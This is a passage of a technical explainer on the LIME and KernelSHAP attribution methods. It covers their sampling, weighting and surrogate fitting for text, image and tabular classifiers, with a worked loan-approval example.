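# LIME and KernelSHAP: explaining single predictions of a black-box classifier with local linear models

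## What the two methods explain and the procedure they share

LIME and KernelSHAP explain a single prediction of a machine-learning classifier. A classifier takes an input, such as an email, a photograph or a loan application, and returns a probability for each possible class. The two methods break one of these probabilities down into numbers, one for each part of the input, showing how far that part pushed the probability up or down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a patient for whom a model predicts flu. Sneezing and headache have positive numbers, the absence of fatigue has a negative one, and a doctor can compare this list with what she knows about the disease.

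LIME and KernelSHAP, as normally used, split one prediction into contributions, usually called attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat attribution as one narrow kind of explanation among several. The two methods don't normally provide the other kinds, which point to similar past cases, state a rule, or describe a change to the input that would have altered the outcome.

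### Black box, post hoc, model-agnostic, local

Both methods treat the classifier as a black box, meaning that the explainer uses only the inputs it sends in and the class probabilities it gets back. The term describes the explainer's access to the model, so even a logistic regression with ten readable coefficients is a black box if the explainer doesn't use them.

The two methods are also post hoc, meaning that they are applied after training and do not change the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) contrasts post-hoc explanation with transparency, which concerns how a model works. A post-hoc explanation gives further information about a model's predictions, often without revealing the mechanism behind them. A LIME chart, for example, summarises how the output responded to changes in the input, and quite different mechanisms could have produced the same responses.

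A model-agnostic method needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier. The documentation of the SHAP software accordingly says that it can explain "the output of any function". *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), a position paper by LIME's inventors, argues for separating the explanation from the model in this way. A company can then replace its model without retraining its staff to read a new kind of explanation, and it can compare two rival models on the same terms. The explanation can also use units that are easier to understand than the model's. For example, a classifier may compute with embeddings (long lists of numbers that stand for words) while the explanation uses the words themselves. The same paper acknowledges that some settings require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may be unacceptable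 there however well someone explains it. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* adds that a LIME or SHAP explanation is itself a kind of model, an estimate added on top of the classifier, and so may be a poor basis for justifying a high-stakes decision.

Finally, "local" means that the explanation concerns one input, the instance x, whereas a global explanation describes a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. A feature that matters a great deal on average may be irrelevant to a particular instance, and a flexible model may use the same feature differently from one instance to another, depending on the input's other features. Locality is partly a compromise. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it often impossible to summarise a complex model faithfully in a form that people can read, so they settled for describing its behaviour around one instance.

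### Why anyone would explain a single prediction

The best-known case for explaining single predictions uses the 20 Newsgroups dataset, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Its 94% accuracy on posts it was not trained on would have satisfied most people, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either belief. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

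The held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same quirks, so accuracy on them could not reveal the problem. When the researchers tested the classifier on web pages about the two subjects, 819 for each class, its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Removing the headers was not enough, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

The explanation supplied only some words with weights. A human reader had to know that the words were irrelevant, and a count in the training data then confirmed the reader's suspicion. Attributions typically show where to look, and other evidence is needed to reach a conclusion.

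One can also check an attribution by deleting the words and querying the model again. Ribeiro's April 2016 post *LIME* does this for a random forest (a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees) trained on the same two groups. For one newsgroup post, the forest's predicted probability of atheism was 0.57, and LIME gave the header words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. With both words deleted, the probability was close to the value expected from the weights, 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31.

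### The procedure in five steps

LIME and KernelSHAP compute their numbers with the same procedure. The post just mentioned has a small example, the four-word review "I hate this movie".

1. **Choose the switchable features.** In text these are usually words, in an image patches of similar pixels, in a table the columns. Their number is d, and here d = 4.
2. **Draw masks.** A mask z is a list of d zeros and ones, where 1 keeps a feature and 0 switches it off. The mask of all ones is the instance itself. Four words allow 2⁴ = 16 masks. Twenty features allow 1,048,576, so for most inputs the explainer can only draw a sample.
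3. **Turn each mask into an input and query the classifier.** The mask (1, 1, 0, 1) becomes "I hate movie", and the explainer records the probability that comes back. Deleting a word is easy. A loan application cannot simply lack an income, so the explainer must put some other value in its place, and the choice of that value affects the result.
4. **Weight the samples.** Some masks count for more than others in the fit. LIME gives more weight to masks that stay close to the instance. KernelSHAP sets the weight by the number of features that a mask keeps, using a formula derived from game theory.
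5. **Fit a linear surrogate and read its coefficients.** The surrogate is a simple model that takes the mask as its input and tries to reproduce the recorded probabilities. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The surrogate has the form

g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ zᵢ

where the sum runs over the d features. The constant φ₀ is the surrogate's output with everything switched off. Each φᵢ is the amount that the surrogate adds when feature i is on. For the review one would expect a large coefficient for "hate", negative if the class is "positive review", and coefficients near zero for the other three words.

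*The Query Channel* (2026) describes both methods as measurement problems, in which each mask is one measurement of the classifier and the coefficients are the unknowns to recover. In these terms, the two methods differ in how they sample masks and in what they minimise when they fit. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places both in a family of 26 methods that simulate the removal of features. Methods in this family vary in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they study, and how they summarise each feature's influence. LIME and KernelSHAP both study the prediction itself but differ in the other two respects.

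Every mask requires at least one call to the classifier, which can take a lot of computation when the classifier is a large model. *Jevidence* (2026), a paper on finding the parts of a document that a model's decision depends on, still uses LIME and KernelSHAP as baselines and limits each to 32 altered documents per question.

With d = 20, the surrogate has only 21 numbers to represent more than a million possible outputs. It has no term for a pair of features, so it cannot express an interaction, which is an effect of two or more features together that differs from the sum of their separate effects. The position paper by Ribeiro and colleagues gives the example of a neural network that classified the sentence "This is not bad." as positive only because of the combination of "not" and "bad". LIME gave each of the two words a positive weight, so a reader who took the chart literally would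 conclude that "bad" is a positive word on its own.

A classifier with several classes gets a separate explanation for each class. The explainer treats the probability of one class as the output f(x) and fits the linear model for that class alone. In the LIME paper, an image network gave one photograph a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador", and each label had its own set of highlighted patches. The same patch can count for one label and against another, so an attribution means little until the reader knows which class it refers to.

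### Where the methods came from

The game-theoretic approach is the older of the two. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) starts from a flaw in earlier general-purpose methods, which hid one feature at a time and recorded the change in the prediction. In the logical expression (1 OR 1), hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so these methods give both values a contribution of zero, even though together they determine the result.

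Štrumbelj and Kononenko addressed this by considering every subset of features. If both values are hidden, the result is 1 in three of the four possible cases, so its probability is 3/4. If either value is visible, the probability is 1. The two values together therefore raise the probability by 1/4, and they credit each value with 1/8. They proved that this way of dividing credit yields the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a joint gain among players. A feature's Shapley value is its average added contribution over all orders in which one can switch the features on. An earlier version of their method retrained the classifier for each subset, but the 2010 version needed only the inputs and outputs of an existing classifier.

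LIME, presented at the 2016 conference on Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining (KDD), started from approximation rather than from fairness or game theory. A function too complicated to describe as a whole may be nearly linear close to one point. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, then showed that a regression of LIME's type returns Shapley values if the masks are given the right weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all use the additive surrogate g(z) given above. They proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values as the common measure, and KernelSHAP, which they described as "Linear LIME + Shapley values", as a way to estimate them for any model.

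### A loan application as a running example

The arithmetic of both methods is easiest to follow with three features, so the rest of this report uses an invented example in which a bank's classifier gives an applicant a 0.80 probability of approval. The features are the applicant's income (A), debt (B) and payment history (C).

To explain the 0.80, we need to know what the classifier returns when it has only some of this information. The value function v(S) is the model output assigned to the case where only the features in the set S are known. Defining that output for a real model is hard, and Sarpong and Commey say that how to define it is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. Here we take the values as given.

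| Known features S | Mask (A, B, C) | Approval probability v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0.30 |
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 0.40 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 0.30 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 |
| A, B | (1, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| A, C | (1, 0, 1) | 0.60 |
| B, C | (0, 1, 1) | 0.50 |
| A, B, C | (1, 1, 1) | 0.80 |

With nothing known, the probability is 0.30, so the three features have a rise of 0.50 to account for. Income adds 0.10 on its own. Payment history adds 0.20, whatever else is known. Debt on its own adds nothing: v(B) equals v(none), and v(B, C) equals v(C). Once income is known, though, debt adds 0.20, taking 0.40 to 0.60 without payment history and 0.60 to 0.80 with it. One can imagine a reason, since the size of a debt means little until one knows the income that has to service it. In symbols,

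v = 0.30 + 0.10 z_A + 0.20 z_C + 0.20 z_A z_B

and the last term is an interaction.

Simple ways of scoring the features miscount that interaction term. Removing each feature on its own from the full application lowers the output by 0.30 for income, 0.20 for debt and 0.20 for payment history. These drops total 0.70, more than the 0.50 to be explained, because the interaction is counted twice. Adding each feature on its own to the empty application gives gains of 0.10, 0 and 0.20, which total only 0.30 because the interaction is left out.

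An additive surrogate has one coefficient for income and one for debt, but none for the pair. Income accounts for the 0.10 and payment history for the first 0.20. Income and debt produce the remaining 0.20 only together, so the explanation needs a rule for dividing it between them.

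## How LIME switches parts of an input off

The loan example assumed an approval probability for every mask. In practice, LIME has to turn each mask into an input that the classifier accepts, and it does this differently for text, images and tables.

### Parts that people can read

A classifier receives a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels as 268,203 numbers. An explanation with one coefficient per number would be useless to a reader, and fitting it would require at least as many queries to the classifier as there are coefficients. LIME therefore also describes the instance in parts that a person can recognise, such as words instead of embeddings, or patches of an image instead of individual pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues call this description the interpretable representation and the image patches superpixels.

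The rules for turning a mask into a complete input are mostly conventions. The documentation of LIME and a copy of its source code on uithub, a site that shows code repositories as plain text, give these defaults:

| | Text | Images | Tables (numeric columns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchable part | each distinct word | each superpixel | each column |
| Meaning of "off" | all occurrences deleted | patch filled with its own average colour | value drawn from a different quarter of the data |
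| Chance that a part is on | just under 1/2 in a long text | 1/2 | about 1/4 |
| Samples per explanation | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The choice of parts limits what LIME can explain, even though it works with any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone belongs to the whole picture, so no list of important patches can convey it. If LIME fills the switched-off patches with grey, each one removes a little of the tone, and the credit spreads over the entire image. The library's default, which fills each patch with its average colour, works even worse here because that colour is also sepia, so the tone would remain even with every patch switched off.

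For text, LIME can only switch off words that the document contains. If a classifier marks a review as negative because it lacks any word of praise, the explanation has no term for the missing praise.

### Text: deleting words

The library first splits the text at any character other than a letter, digit or underscore. Each distinct word becomes one switchable feature, however often it occurs, while spaces and punctuation always stay. One of the library's tests uses the string "Please, take your time. Please". This yields four features, and the first covers both occurrences of "Please".

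By default, LIME treats "The" and "the" as different words and splits "don't" into "don" and "t". If the text also contains "can't", the two "t"s form a single feature. Users can supply their own splitting function if they want larger units, such as phrases or sentences.

To draw a mask, LIME picks the number of distinct words to delete, with every number from 1 to d equally likely. It then picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. Take the invented review "The food was good, the service was not." It has eight words but only seven features, because "was" appears twice:

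(The, food, was, good, the, service, not)

Suppose LIME draws the number 2 and then the words "was" and "good". The mask is (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). Three words disappear, and the classifier receives "The food, the service not." with some stray spaces. If the classifier returns a probability of 0.35 for "positive review", LIME stores the mask and 0.35 as one row of data for the fit. The first of the 5,000 rows is always the unaltered review.

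Seven features allow only 2⁷ = 128 different masks, so most of the 5,000 queries repeat earlier ones, but the library still sends them all. About one in seven queries (some 714) contains no words, because LIME is as likely to delete all seven words as any other number of them. These empty texts barely affect the result, since LIME gives them almost no weight in the fit, but they still require model calls. They can also cause problems in other software. A comment in the code of ferret, a package that applies LIME to transformer language models, lists empty strings as a case that the deletion option cannot yet handle.

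Deleting one word can also change the classifier's inputs for the remaining words. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, study classifiers that use TF-IDF, a common scheme that scores each word by how frequent it is in the document and how rare it is elsewhere, then rescales the scores so that their squares add up to 1. In a document of four equally rare words that occur once each, every word scores 1/√4 = 0.50. Deleting one word reduces its score to 0 and raises the other three to 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, so all four inputs change even though only one entry in LIME's mask does.

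Deleting a word also pulls the remaining words together, which is a drawback for models that depend on word order. The library has a setting that instead replaces the word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" and gives each position in the text its own feature, so the same word can matter in one place and not in another. The documentation recommends this setting only for classifiers that use word order. Transformers often have a special mask token for hidden text, and ferret lets the user choose between inserting that token and removing the word, because the results differ.

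### Images: covering patches

By default, LIME finds superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups points that lie close together. The superpixels therefore follow colour and position, and may not match the objects in the picture. *Image and Text Classification LIME*, a tutorial for the software library Captum, avoids this by using a dataset in which every photograph comes with outlines of its objects. Each outlined object becomes one feature, which is easier to interpret, but few real images have such outlines.

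The original paper and the library differ in how they choose which patches to switch off and how they fill them. Ribeiro and colleagues used the same sampling rule for images as for text, first drawing the number of parts and then the parts themselves, and they greyed out the patches that were off. The library instead flips a fair coin for each patch and fills a switched-off patch with its own average colour. Users can choose a fixed colour with the hide_color setting, which the documentation doesn't explain. The R version, distributed by tidymodels, has its own defaults of 50 superpixels, a grey background and a removal probability of 0.5. Two LIME explanations of the same photograph may therefore be based on quite different altered images.

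Because LIME flips a coin for each superpixel, about 96% of the masks for an image with 100 superpixels keep between 40 and 60 of them. A mask that switches off ten or fewer is too improbable to turn up in 1,000 samples, whereas under the rule for text, a tenth of the masks for a 100-word document delete ten words or fewer. So apart from the original, LIME's neighbourhood for an image consists of pictures with roughly half their area covered.

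How the segmentation cuts up an object also changes the scores. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) shows this with an artificial detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are bright and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape lies across p superpixels and LIME fills switched-off superpixels with black. The detector then outputs 1 only if all p superpixels are on. When one is on, the other p − 1 are also on with probability 1/2^(p−1). When it is off, the output is always 0. Its coefficient is therefore about 1/2^(p−1).

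When a shape lies inside a single superpixel, that superpixel scores 1. If the same shape is split across two superpixels, each scores 0.5, and if it is split across four, each scores 0.125, for a total of 0.5. Garreau and Mardaoui ran the library on a handwritten digit with 1,000 samples, five times for each case, and the scores matched the formula. The detector was the same throughout, so only the superpixel boundaries could have caused the decline. A large object that the segmentation breaks into many pieces may therefore look less important than a small one that it leaves whole.

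The fill colour determines which differences LIME can detect. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a patch can score close to zero, even if the classifier depends on it, when the fill resembles the original patch. A patch of clear blue sky, for example, looks almost the same after averaging. Quickshift makes this more likely because it groups pixels of similar colour into patches. Averaging then mostly removes texture and edges, so the output of a classifier that relies on colour will hardly change.

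Switching patches off by filling them with black can hide the importance of patches that are already black. For example, in a white digit on a black background, the gaps on the left side distinguish a 3 from an 8, but filling them with black changes nothing, so they score zero. A sensible check is to repeat the explanation with a second fill colour and see which patches keep their scores.

### Tables: drawing new values

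LIME can't remove a value from a table row, so it draws a new one. Despite its flu example, Ribeiro and colleagues' paper covered only text and images, and the version for tables came with the library. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the tabular version's default procedure for numeric columns.

1. **Cut each column at its quartiles.** The user supplies a set of training rows, which need not be the rows that trained the classifier. Three cut points divide each column into four bins with about a quarter of the rows in each. For every bin, LIME computes the mean and standard deviation of the values inside it.
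2. **Draw a bin for each column.** All four bins are equally likely, and the draws for different columns are independent.
3. **Draw a value inside the bin.** The value comes from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve with the bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
4. **Record the mask.** A column gets a 1 if the drawn bin is the one that contains the instance's own value, and a 0 otherwise.

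LIME also uses the bins to word its explanations. One of the library's tests uses the iris dataset, a standard collection of flower measurements, and splits petal length at 1.60, 4.35 and 5.10 centimetres. For a flower with petals of 4.7 centimetres, an explanation would attach the petal-length coefficient to the statement "4.35 < petal length (cm) <= 5.10". Garreau and von Luxburg see producing such statements as the purpose of binning. The statements are clearer than a column name alone because they give a range of values.

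The code departs slightly from the second step. Hugging Face's copy, *lime tabular*, draws each bin in proportion to its share of the training rows. This makes no practical difference when the quartiles divide the data evenly. But if more than half of the applicants have no debt, the first two cut points coincide and the library merges the bins between them, so the bin for zero gets more than half of the draws.

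The documentation's summary of the table explainer describes a different procedure, in which LIME perturbs numeric features by drawing from a normal distribution and rescaling the draws with the column's mean and standard deviation. The code does this only if the user turns binning off. The surrogate then takes the numeric values instead of zeros and ones. The samples centre on the average row of the training data unless the user asks for samples around the instance.

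Categorical columns, such as occupation or region, need no bins. LIME draws a category according to its frequency in the training data and records a 1 if it matches the instance's category. If the instance's category is rare, few samples will match it. For example, if 2% of the training rows share the applicant's occupation, about 100 of the 5,000 samples will have it.

The user has to declare which columns are categorical and code their values as whole numbers. LIME treats every other column as continuous. If the user forgets to declare an occupation column with codes from 0 to 9, LIME will split the codes at their quartiles and may pass the classifier an applicant with occupation 3.7. LIME treats counts the same way, so a sampled applicant can have 1.6 children.

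### Three consequences for tables

In the loan example, suppose the quartiles of income are 30,000, 45,000 and 70,000, the quartiles of debt are 3,000, 8,000 and 15,000, and payment history is a categorical column.

| | Income | Debt | Payment history | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 52,000 | 9,000 | none missed | (1, 1, 1) |
| Sample 1 | 61,300 | 2,100 | none missed | (1, 0, 1) |
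| Sample 2 | 24,800 | 11,400 | two missed | (0, 1, 0) |
| Sample 3 | 47,500 | 14,200 | none missed | (1, 1, 1) |

Sample 3 has the same mask as the applicant but describes a person with less income and more debt. This can happen because "on" in a numeric column means only that the value lies in the same bin as the applicant's. Only the first row contains the applicant's exact figures. Many different rows can therefore share a mask, and the classifier may approve some and reject others. If the bank's model had a sharp cut-off at an income of 50,000, for example, samples on both sides of it would count as having the applicant's income. This problem doesn't arise with text and images, where the mask fixes the input completely, so a deterministic classifier always gives the same answer for the same mask.

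A second consequence, which Garreau and von Luxburg stress, is that two instances in the same bins get the same sampling scheme. Incomes of 46,000 and 69,000 fall in the same bin, so if two applicants with these incomes also match in their other columns, LIME queries the classifier on the same population of invented people for both, apart from the first row and random noise. Someone who earns 71,000 falls into the next bin and gets different masks for the same draws, although 71,000 is much closer to 69,000 than 46,000 is. The procedure is local only in that it takes into account which bins the instance occupies.

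The masks are also mostly far from the instance. With ten numeric columns, a sample matches the instance's bins in 2.5 columns on average, and in all ten about once in a million draws. LIME's neighbourhood weights can favour the closer samples, but only among those already drawn.

Finally, LIME draws each column separately, so its samples lose even strong correlations between columns in the training data, as Garreau and von Luxburg note. In the iris data, all flowers with petals at most 0.3 centimetres wide have petals less than 2 centimetres long. Yet about one in sixteen of LIME's samples combines this narrowest width bin with the longest length bin, above 5.10 centimetres. LIME still uses the classifier's answers for these samples in its fit, although no such flower exists in the data.

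The bell curves can also misrepresent single columns. Garreau and von Luxburg mention financial data, where extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian distribution. The top income bin might run from 70,000 to several million, and a bell curve around its mean describes those incomes poorly.

The LIME project's list of planned improvements, in the copy on uithub, includes better alternatives to binning and better ways to sample around a table row. One suggestion is conditional sampling, which would draw a column's value based on the values in the other columns. The default procedure still draws each column independently.

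## How LIME weights the samples and fits a short linear model

Once LIME has the classifier's output for each mask, it only has to fit a regression, which needs no further calls to the classifier. The result depends on each sample's weight and on how many features the surrogate may use.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an instance x as the surrogate that minimises the sum of two terms:

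ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ]

"Argmin" means the g for which the total in brackets is smallest. G is the family of models the explanation may come from. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models, but their definition also allows decision trees and lists of rules. The loss L measures how badly g reproduces the outputs of the classifier f, and the neighbourhood weight π sets how much each sample counts in L. The complexity penalty Ω measures how hard g is to read. It could be the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model.

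Reducing one of the two terms usually increases the other. A surrogate that uses 300 words of a document usually fits better than one that uses ten, but nobody can take in 300 coefficients at once.

For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the samples, and f(z) is the classifier's output for the input built from mask z. In the restaurant review example from the previous section, the classifier returned 0.35 for "The food, the service not." If a candidate surrogate gives 0.45 for the same mask, its squared error is 0.01. This sample has a weight of 0.83 under the library's default settings, so it adds 0.0083 to the loss.

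### How much each sample counts

The weight comes from an exponential kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

D is the distance between the sample and the instance, and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 1 at D = 0, 0.37 at D = σ, and 0.02 at D = 2σ. A small σ therefore confines the fit to close neighbours, while a very large σ gives all samples almost equal weight.

Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood* shows how the kernel width changes an explanation, using an example with a single influential feature. A random forest learns data that follow a wave, and LIME explains its prediction at a point where the curve is falling. With a kernel width of 0.08, the surrogate has a slope of −4.5, which matches the curve at that point. With a width of 2, the average slope is +0.64, because the line now follows the trend of the whole dataset. A reader of the second explanation would conclude that raising the feature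 raises the prediction, although near this point it lowers the prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance (L2) for images. According to LIME's documentation, the software uses a different distance for images. The table gives the software's default settings and the resulting weights.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the library | cosine, times 100 | cosine | Euclidean |
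| Default kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75√d |
| Weight with 10% of features off | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Weight with 50% off | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Weight with 75% off | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Weight with everything off | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.41 |

The library's kernel also differs from the paper's. The library takes the square root of the exponential, so the weight is exp(−D²/(2·width²)), and a library width of 1 corresponds to σ = √2 ≈ 1.41 in the paper's formula. Copying a value of σ from the paper into the software therefore gives a wider neighbourhood than intended.

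The cosine distance depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. Here the lists are the mask and the mask of all ones, and Mardaoui and Garreau show that the distance then depends only on how many features are off:

D = 1 − √(share of features kept)

The sample from the restaurant review keeps five of its seven distinct words, so D = 1 − √(5/7) ≈ 0.155. The code multiplies D by 100 for text, so the width of 25 is equivalent to 0.25, the default for images. The sample's weight is exp(−0.155²/(2 × 0.25²)) ≈ 0.83.

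Distance depends only on the number of words deleted, so deleting "The" and "food" puts a sample as far from the original as deleting "good" and "not", although the second deletion changes the meaning far more. In an image, covering a small superpixel adds as much distance as covering a large one.

For images, the weights make little difference. Nearly all the masks for an image with 100 superpixels keep between 40 and 60 of them, so their weights fall between 0.34 and 0.67. The weights matter more for text, where some samples are nearly intact and others nearly empty.

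### Choosing K features

Ribeiro and colleagues keep the explanation short with a strict limit. The user picks a number K, and the penalty is

Ω(g) = 0 if g has at most K non-zero coefficients, and ∞ otherwise.

The penalty thus rules out any surrogate with more than K features, however well it fits, and is zero for any surrogate within the limit. Least squares can find the coefficients once the K features are known, but finding the best set is hard because a feature that looks useless on its own may help in combination with others. A document with 100 distinct words has about 17 trillion sets of ten words, and an exhaustive search would need a separate regression for each. Ribeiro and colleagues call the exact problem intractable and approximate it with a two-step procedure that they name K-LASSO.

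1. **Select the features with the lasso.** The lasso is a regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead of counting the coefficients. scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.LassoLars* documentation gives the objective as the squared error divided by 2n, plus α Σ|wᵢ|, where n is the number of samples and α sets the strength of the penalty. With a large enough α, every coefficient is zero. As α falls, features enter the model one after another, and the sequence of solutions is called the lasso path. K-LASSO follows the path to a point where K features have non-zero coefficients.
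2. **Fit those features again by least squares.** The lasso's penalty pulls the coefficients of the selected features towards zero too, so their values understate the effects. K-LASSO keeps the selection, discards the values and fits the K features again without the penalty.

The result is always a valid short explanation, but the lasso may have missed a set of K features that fits better.

### What the library does by default

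The library offers K-LASSO's first step as one of several ways to select features:

- *lasso_path* selects features along the lasso path.
- *forward_selection* starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that improves the fit most. With 100 words and K = 6, this takes 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96 + 95 = 585 small regressions.
- *highest_weights* fits all the features at once and keeps the K with the largest coefficients in absolute value.
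- *none* keeps every feature.
- *auto*, the default, uses forward selection for K up to 6 and highest weights for larger K.

For text and tables, K defaults to 10, so LIME selects features by highest weights. With the default settings, it never runs the lasso, although the paper presents the lasso as part of the method. For images, the limit is 100,000 features, so LIME in effect fits a coefficient for every superpixel. The display function then highlights five of them by default.

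The final fit differs from the paper as well. Instead of plain least squares, the library uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients:

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + λ Σ wᵢ², with λ = 1

The library leaves the constant term out of the penalty. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients towards zero but usually doesn't make any of them exactly zero, so it doesn't shorten the explanation.

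With the default 5,000 samples, this penalty hardly matters. Mardaoui and Garreau explain that the first sum grows with the number of samples and the second with the number of features, and 5,000 samples far outnumber a few dozen words. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on tables by explaining one prediction of a linear model 100 times at each of three penalties. The coefficients looked the same for λ = 0 and λ = 1, and were visibly smaller at λ = 1,000. For a table with ten numeric columns and the default width, one can calculate that λ = 1 reduces the coefficients by about 0.2%.

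The penalty does matter when the samples have little total weight. If a user cuts the samples from 5,000 to 50 to save model calls, λ stays at 1, and the same calculation gives a reduction of roughly a sixth. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that narrow kernels have a similar effect. With ten columns and a width of 0.5, the weights of all 5,000 samples add up to about 1.1 on average, and most of that comes from the unaltered instance. The penalty then shrinks the coefficients almost to zero, and a chart of tiny bars could mislead a reader into thinking that no feature matters.

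The time LIME needs to explain a prediction depends mainly on the classifier. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. Explaining a prediction of Inception, an image network, took around ten minutes. The size of the training dataset doesn't affect how long the sampling and the fit take.

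### The loan example

The loan example has three features, so we can fit the surrogate to all eight masks instead of a sample. Let each mask appear once and let D be the Euclidean distance between masks, so that D² is the number of features switched off. Each feature that is off then multiplies the weight by exp(−1/σ²). It is convenient to replace σ with

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

which is the share of the total weight that falls on masks with a given feature on. A very wide kernel gives q = 1/2, because all the masks then count equally. As the kernel narrows, q approaches 1.

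The approval probabilities follow the formula from the first section:

v = 0.30 + 0.10 z_A + 0.20 z_C + 0.20 z_A z_B

All of this is already linear except the interaction between income (A) and debt (B), so the fit only has to find the best linear stand-in for z_A z_B. One can rewrite the product as

z_A z_B = q z_A + q z_B − q² + (z_A − q)(z_B − q)

Under these weights, the last term averages to zero and is uncorrelated with each of the three features. No linear model can capture any of it, so least squares leaves it out. What remains gives the coefficients:

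- income: w_A = 0.10 + 0.20q
- debt: w_B = 0.20q
- payment history: w_C = 0.20
- constant: w₀ = 0.30 − 0.20q²

| | q = 1/2 | q = 3/4 | q → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Debt | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Payment history | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.10 |
| Surrogate's output for the applicant | 0.75 | 0.7875 | 0.80 |

All three columns use the same classifier and applicant. Only the kernel width differs, yet the score for debt doubles from left to right. The score for payment history stays the same because that feature is not part of the interaction.

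With equal weights (q = 1/2), each coefficient is the feature's average effect over all combinations of the other features. Debt adds nothing in the two combinations without income and 0.20 in the two with it, which averages 0.10. When q is close to 1, only the full application and its nearest neighbours count, so each coefficient is the drop in approval from removing that feature alone. These drops total more than the 0.50 to be explained, as in the first section, and the surrogate's constant falls to 0.10 to compensate. The classifier's output with nothing known is 0.30, so one shouldn't read LIME's constant as a baseline prediction.

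The middle column, with q = 3/4, corresponds to σ ≈ 0.95 in the paper's formula. Here is the fit for every mask:

| Known features | Weight | Classifier | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0.80 | 0.7875 | +0.0125 |
| A, B | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.5875 | +0.0125 |
| A, C | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.6375 | −0.0375 |
| B, C | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.5375 | −0.0375 |
| A | 1/9 | 0.40 | 0.4375 | −0.0375 |
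| B | 1/9 | 0.30 | 0.3375 | −0.0375 |
| C | 1/9 | 0.50 | 0.3875 | +0.1125 |
| none | 1/27 | 0.30 | 0.1875 | +0.1125 |

The errors are largest where the weights are small, as intended. But the surrogate is wrong even for the applicant's own probability, giving 0.7875 instead of 0.80. The instance is just one of the samples in LIME's objective, so the surrogate can be wrong there if this improves the fit elsewhere. In this example the shortfall is 0.20(1 − q)², which approaches zero only as the kernel becomes very narrow. KernelSHAP requires the surrogate to match the classifier's output for the instance exactly.

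The library reports the surrogate's output for the instance, which users can compare with the classifier's prediction. It also reports R², the share of the weighted variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In the loan example, R² is 0.90 at q = 1/2 and 0.94 at q = 3/4, and it approaches 1 as the kernel narrows. A high R² is a good sign at a given width, but R² is a poor basis for choosing the width. Kopper points out that many surrogates fit almost perfectly when the kernel is extremely narrow, because "local" then refers to a single observation.

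Now suppose that the bank wants only two features in the explanation, so K = 2, with q still at 3/4. Under these weights the three features are uncorrelated and vary equally, so the lasso lowers all three coefficients by the same amount. As the penalty relaxes, income enters first, then payment history, then debt. Just before debt enters, the lasso's coefficients are 0.10 for income and 0.05 for payment history. Both are 0.15 too low, and the second step of K-LASSO restores them to 0.25 and 0.20. The explanation is now

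g = 0.30 + 0.25 z_A + 0.20 z_C

with an output of 0.75 for the applicant. Debt has disappeared from it, although withholding the applicant's debt would lower the approval probability from 0.80 to 0.60. A feature that is missing from a LIME chart may therefore simply have come in just below the cut-off.

### How local the default for tables is

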